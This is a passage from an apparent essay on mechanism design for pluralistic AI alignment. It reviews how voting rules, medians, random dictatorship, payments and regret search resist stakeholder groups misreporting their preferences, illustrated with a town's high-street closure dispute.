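Jurors normally talk before they vote, and in the example above they could simply pool their evidence. This works if they all want the same thing and know it. In 2006 David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen proved that unanimity supports fully open discussion only if everybody knows that the members have identical preferences. Other voting rules can sometimes support it without that condition. Unanimity gives people more reason to keep quiet about evidence against what they want. For example, a resident might favour the trial but know of a shop that lost trade during an earlier closure. Her story might change a few votes under majority rule, but under unanimity it could block the trial if it worried even one group.

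In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), an article about his research, Feddersen concludes that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". This goes against a common defence of the rule, that people who need everyone's agreement have to listen to one another.

Deliberation has worked better in experiments than in theory. In 2011 Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv published a study of groups of nine that decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Some groups had common interests and others had conflicting ones. Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different results, much as the theory predicts. When members could message each other first, most of the differences disappeared and the groups made better decisions. People usually told the truth about their private information.

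This is encouraging for training stakeholder models on judgements that people make after a discussion, but the study only showed that participants were honest about evidence. The experimenters had assigned their preferences through the payments, so the study did not test whether people are honest about what they would accept. The participants also did not risk losing a street or a business.

### Rankings and medians

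Each proposed defence against strategic reports gives up something the town may want. None of the studies below tested its defence on real groups that stood to gain by lying. Their evidence consists of proofs, simulations and choices people made for other reasons.

The mildest defence is to ignore how strongly groups say they feel. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, fits a small scoring model to each person's comparisons, uses each model to rank the candidate responses, and applies a voting rule to the rankings to pick the winner. Multiplying all of one person's scores by ten doesn't change that person's ranking, so overstating every preference equally achieves nothing. With 20 comparisons per person, the fitted models matched the true preferences between pairs of responses 86 to 91 per cent of the time. But the people were simulated and answered honestly. B could still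 gain in such a system by ranking the weekend trial last, which is the kind of misreporting that Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians to go further. They first show that one dishonest person can, in the worst case, make a method that maximises total satisfaction lose almost all of the satisfaction it could have achieved. By claiming to care intensely about a quality that nobody actually cares about, such as the colour of the lettering, the person can make the method pick a response that happens to have it. The paper then uses Gibbard's theorems to prove that any completely lie-proof method with *k* participants can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible total, or a third with three groups.

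Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie. It assumes that each person's view of a response is a weighted sum of *d* qualities, and works as follows:

1. Estimate each person's weights from *n* comparisons, together with a range of weights that would fit the comparisons almost as well.
2. For each quality, take the median weight across people. Since each person has a range of possible weights, this gives a range of possible medians.
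3. Choose the behaviour that scores best under the least favourable medians in that range.

If the system knew everyone's reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. Because it has to estimate them, a lie can still help a little, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), so using four times as many comparisons halves it.

The method also yields lower average satisfaction than the best possible. Part of this shortfall shrinks with more comparisons, but another part, proportional to √(*d*/*k*), shrinks only as more people take part. The method therefore suits a system with thousands of individual raters much better than one with three stakeholder models.

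The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the system can adjust each quality independently. A chatbot might be able to make its answers shorter without making them less polite, but the town can't give drivers free access to the high street and also make it quiet. The median also gives no group a veto. If A is on the losing side of every quality, the median stays the same however serious A's objections are, which is why exaggerating them is useless.

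### Capping what a group can gain

A different approach lets groups lie but limits how much they can gain. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, tie the limit to the size of the group, meaning everyone with the same favourite. For each option, their method finds the rival that does best against it and records the share of people who prefer the option to that rival. It then gives each option a probability proportional to this share.

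With 22 per cent of the town in A, 48 in B and 30 in C, the share is .78 for N and .22 for each of the other answers. The system therefore leaves the street open with probability .54 and gives each of the others .15. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share *w* of the people can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + *w*)/2 by lying. This limit is weak, since it would allow a group of 22 per cent to reach .61. A tighter version, which uses the recorded shares, limits the probability of A's favourite to .22.

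A can reach that limit by pretending that N is its second choice. Everyone then seems to prefer N to both the trial and the vague answer, so those two drop to zero, leaving N with .78 and P with .22. A's payoff, measured as in the exaggeration game, rises from .157 to .162. The cap makes the gain from lying much smaller, but A still gains slightly here, and its lie eliminates the compromise.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and simulated a single group's attempts to manipulate the result. On average, lying raised the probability of the group's favourite by .061 under ordinary preference training, by .012 under a method that looks for a lottery no alternative can beat by majority, and by .0009 under one setting of their own method. However, their method recommended less popular films. In its most proportional setting, its choice beat a randomly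 chosen film in 60 per cent of comparisons, against 78 per cent for ordinary training.

### Random dictatorship and separate votes

Random dictatorship draws one person at random and lets that person's report decide everything. It has attracted serious interest because honesty is clearly the best policy under it, since a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then they get whatever they reported. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that developers don't need to hold a lottery over models. If each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of fixed features, as they assume, a single model with somewhat random answers can give everyone the same average satisfaction as the lottery, or come as close to it as the developers like.

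The main harm is to people with strong minority interests. If a few people care intensely about something and everyone else leans slightly the other way, the lottery usually follows the slight preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best total can be arbitrarily large.

Random dictatorship lost much less in real data, which recorded people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food deliveries, chatbot responses and trolley problems, which ask whom to save in an unavoidable accident. It lost only a limited part of the best total satisfaction in all four datasets, because a minority with strong preferences rarely faced a majority with weak ones. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who had judged chatbot responses would have been worse off under random dictatorship than if the system had picked a response at random. This was also true when the system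 maximised total satisfaction.

Random dictatorship belongs to a larger family of rules in which people vote separately on every two-way choice the system will face. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying under any of these rules, provided that more support for an option never makes it less likely to be chosen. One rule in the family departs from a default only if everyone votes for the change. A designer can therefore give everyone a veto without giving anyone a reason to lie, as long as people's views on each question don't depend on the answers to the others.

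That condition excludes many of the best compromises. B might accept closed weekends only if the plan includes a review, but B can't express this by voting on each separately. Separate vetoes also prevent bargains, such as the earlier exchange of the weekend trial for free evening parking, even when each person's view of a package is just the sum of their views on its parts. Voting on the whole package would solve both problems, but someone has to choose the package, and the groups can influence that choice by misreporting what they want.

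Wojtowicz and colleagues' results also bear on ordinary preference training. If labellers always pick the response they prefer, and the system later faces the same mix of two-way choices as in training, its answers are equivalent to following a randomly chosen labeller each time, so labellers gain nothing by lying. Such training has also been found to rank responses by their Borda scores, and voters can manipulate a Borda count by placing a strong rival last. Labellers can gain from this tactic when developers use the scores to pick the top response from a long list, but not when the system answers each two-way choice in proportion to the votes.

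### Paying for influence

Economists' standard way to get both honest reports and the best total outcome is to charge people for the effect their reports have on others. Suppose the choice is between the trial and an open street. The trial is worth £60 to A, but would cost B £40 and C £10. The gain exceeds the losses by £10, so the trial goes ahead. A pays the £50 that B and C lose because A took part, and is still £10 better off.

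If B claims that the trial would cost it £100, the street stays open, but B must pay the £50 that its report costs the other groups (A's £60 minus C's £10). B has then paid £50 to avoid a loss of £40, so it no longer gains by exaggerating. B can see that honesty is safe without knowing anything about the others.

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) applies payments to generated text. Advertisers report how much they value different replies to a user's question. The system draws candidate replies from a language model and reweights them according to the reported values. As the number of candidates grows, its output approaches the reference model tilted towards the total of the advertisers' scores. The same formula underlies the geometric mean of tuned models.

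Advertising is an easy case because advertisers expect to pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications, and they are also hard to justify in politics. A pound means less to a rich group than to a poor one, so the rich can afford larger claims. The method also maximises a total, so it is a poor substitute for unanimity. In the example, B tells the truth, loses £40 and receives nothing. Using the money to compensate B would again give it a reason to exaggerate its loss.

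A system that meets the same people repeatedly could reward them with influence instead of money. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan that gives more weight over time to the labellers who prove most accurate. This could work for traffic reports, which drivers can soon check, but not for the groups' values.

### Using behaviour instead of answers

A town could also build its models from behaviour that people can't easily change to influence the system, such as survey answers and votes from before residents knew about it. Behaviour that takes time, effort or money is also harder to fake than an opinion. A driver can say in ten seconds that weekend closures are intolerable, but would have to drive to the high street every Saturday to pretend to depend on it.

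However, such data don't show what people would accept. Records of car journeys show that B's members use the street, but not whether they could put up with parking elsewhere at weekends. Behaviour also depends on the choices available, so a resident who never cycles may dislike cycling or may be afraid of the traffic. Old answers go out of date, and if residents learn that the town will use their current behaviour, organised groups will start to behave strategically. Using such data also intrudes on residents' privacy. The data seem most useful for checking what groups report. If B's model rejects any closure, but its members happily attended a street festival last summer, the town has a good reason to ask them more questions.

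### Searching for profitable lies

Designers can also look for ways to gain by misreporting before they deploy a system. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review work on auctions in which a neural network learns the rules. Researchers measure regret, the most that a participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same, and train the network to keep it low. In the exaggeration game, B's regret is at least .125 when A is honest, and A's is at least .026 when B is honest.

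The search can show only that a group could gain at least a certain amount, because it covers only the lies it tries. An and Du warn that a weak search can underestimate regret, so a system may look resistant to lying in training and then fail against a cleverer participant. For a town, the search would have to include lies that several groups tell together and lies about texts that the system hasn't yet written. It could still be an easy way to compare rules. On the high street, it would show that B has much less to gain from burying the trial under the minimum rule than under the product rule, and that the gain under a threshold depends almost entirely on what happens when the system outputs nothing.
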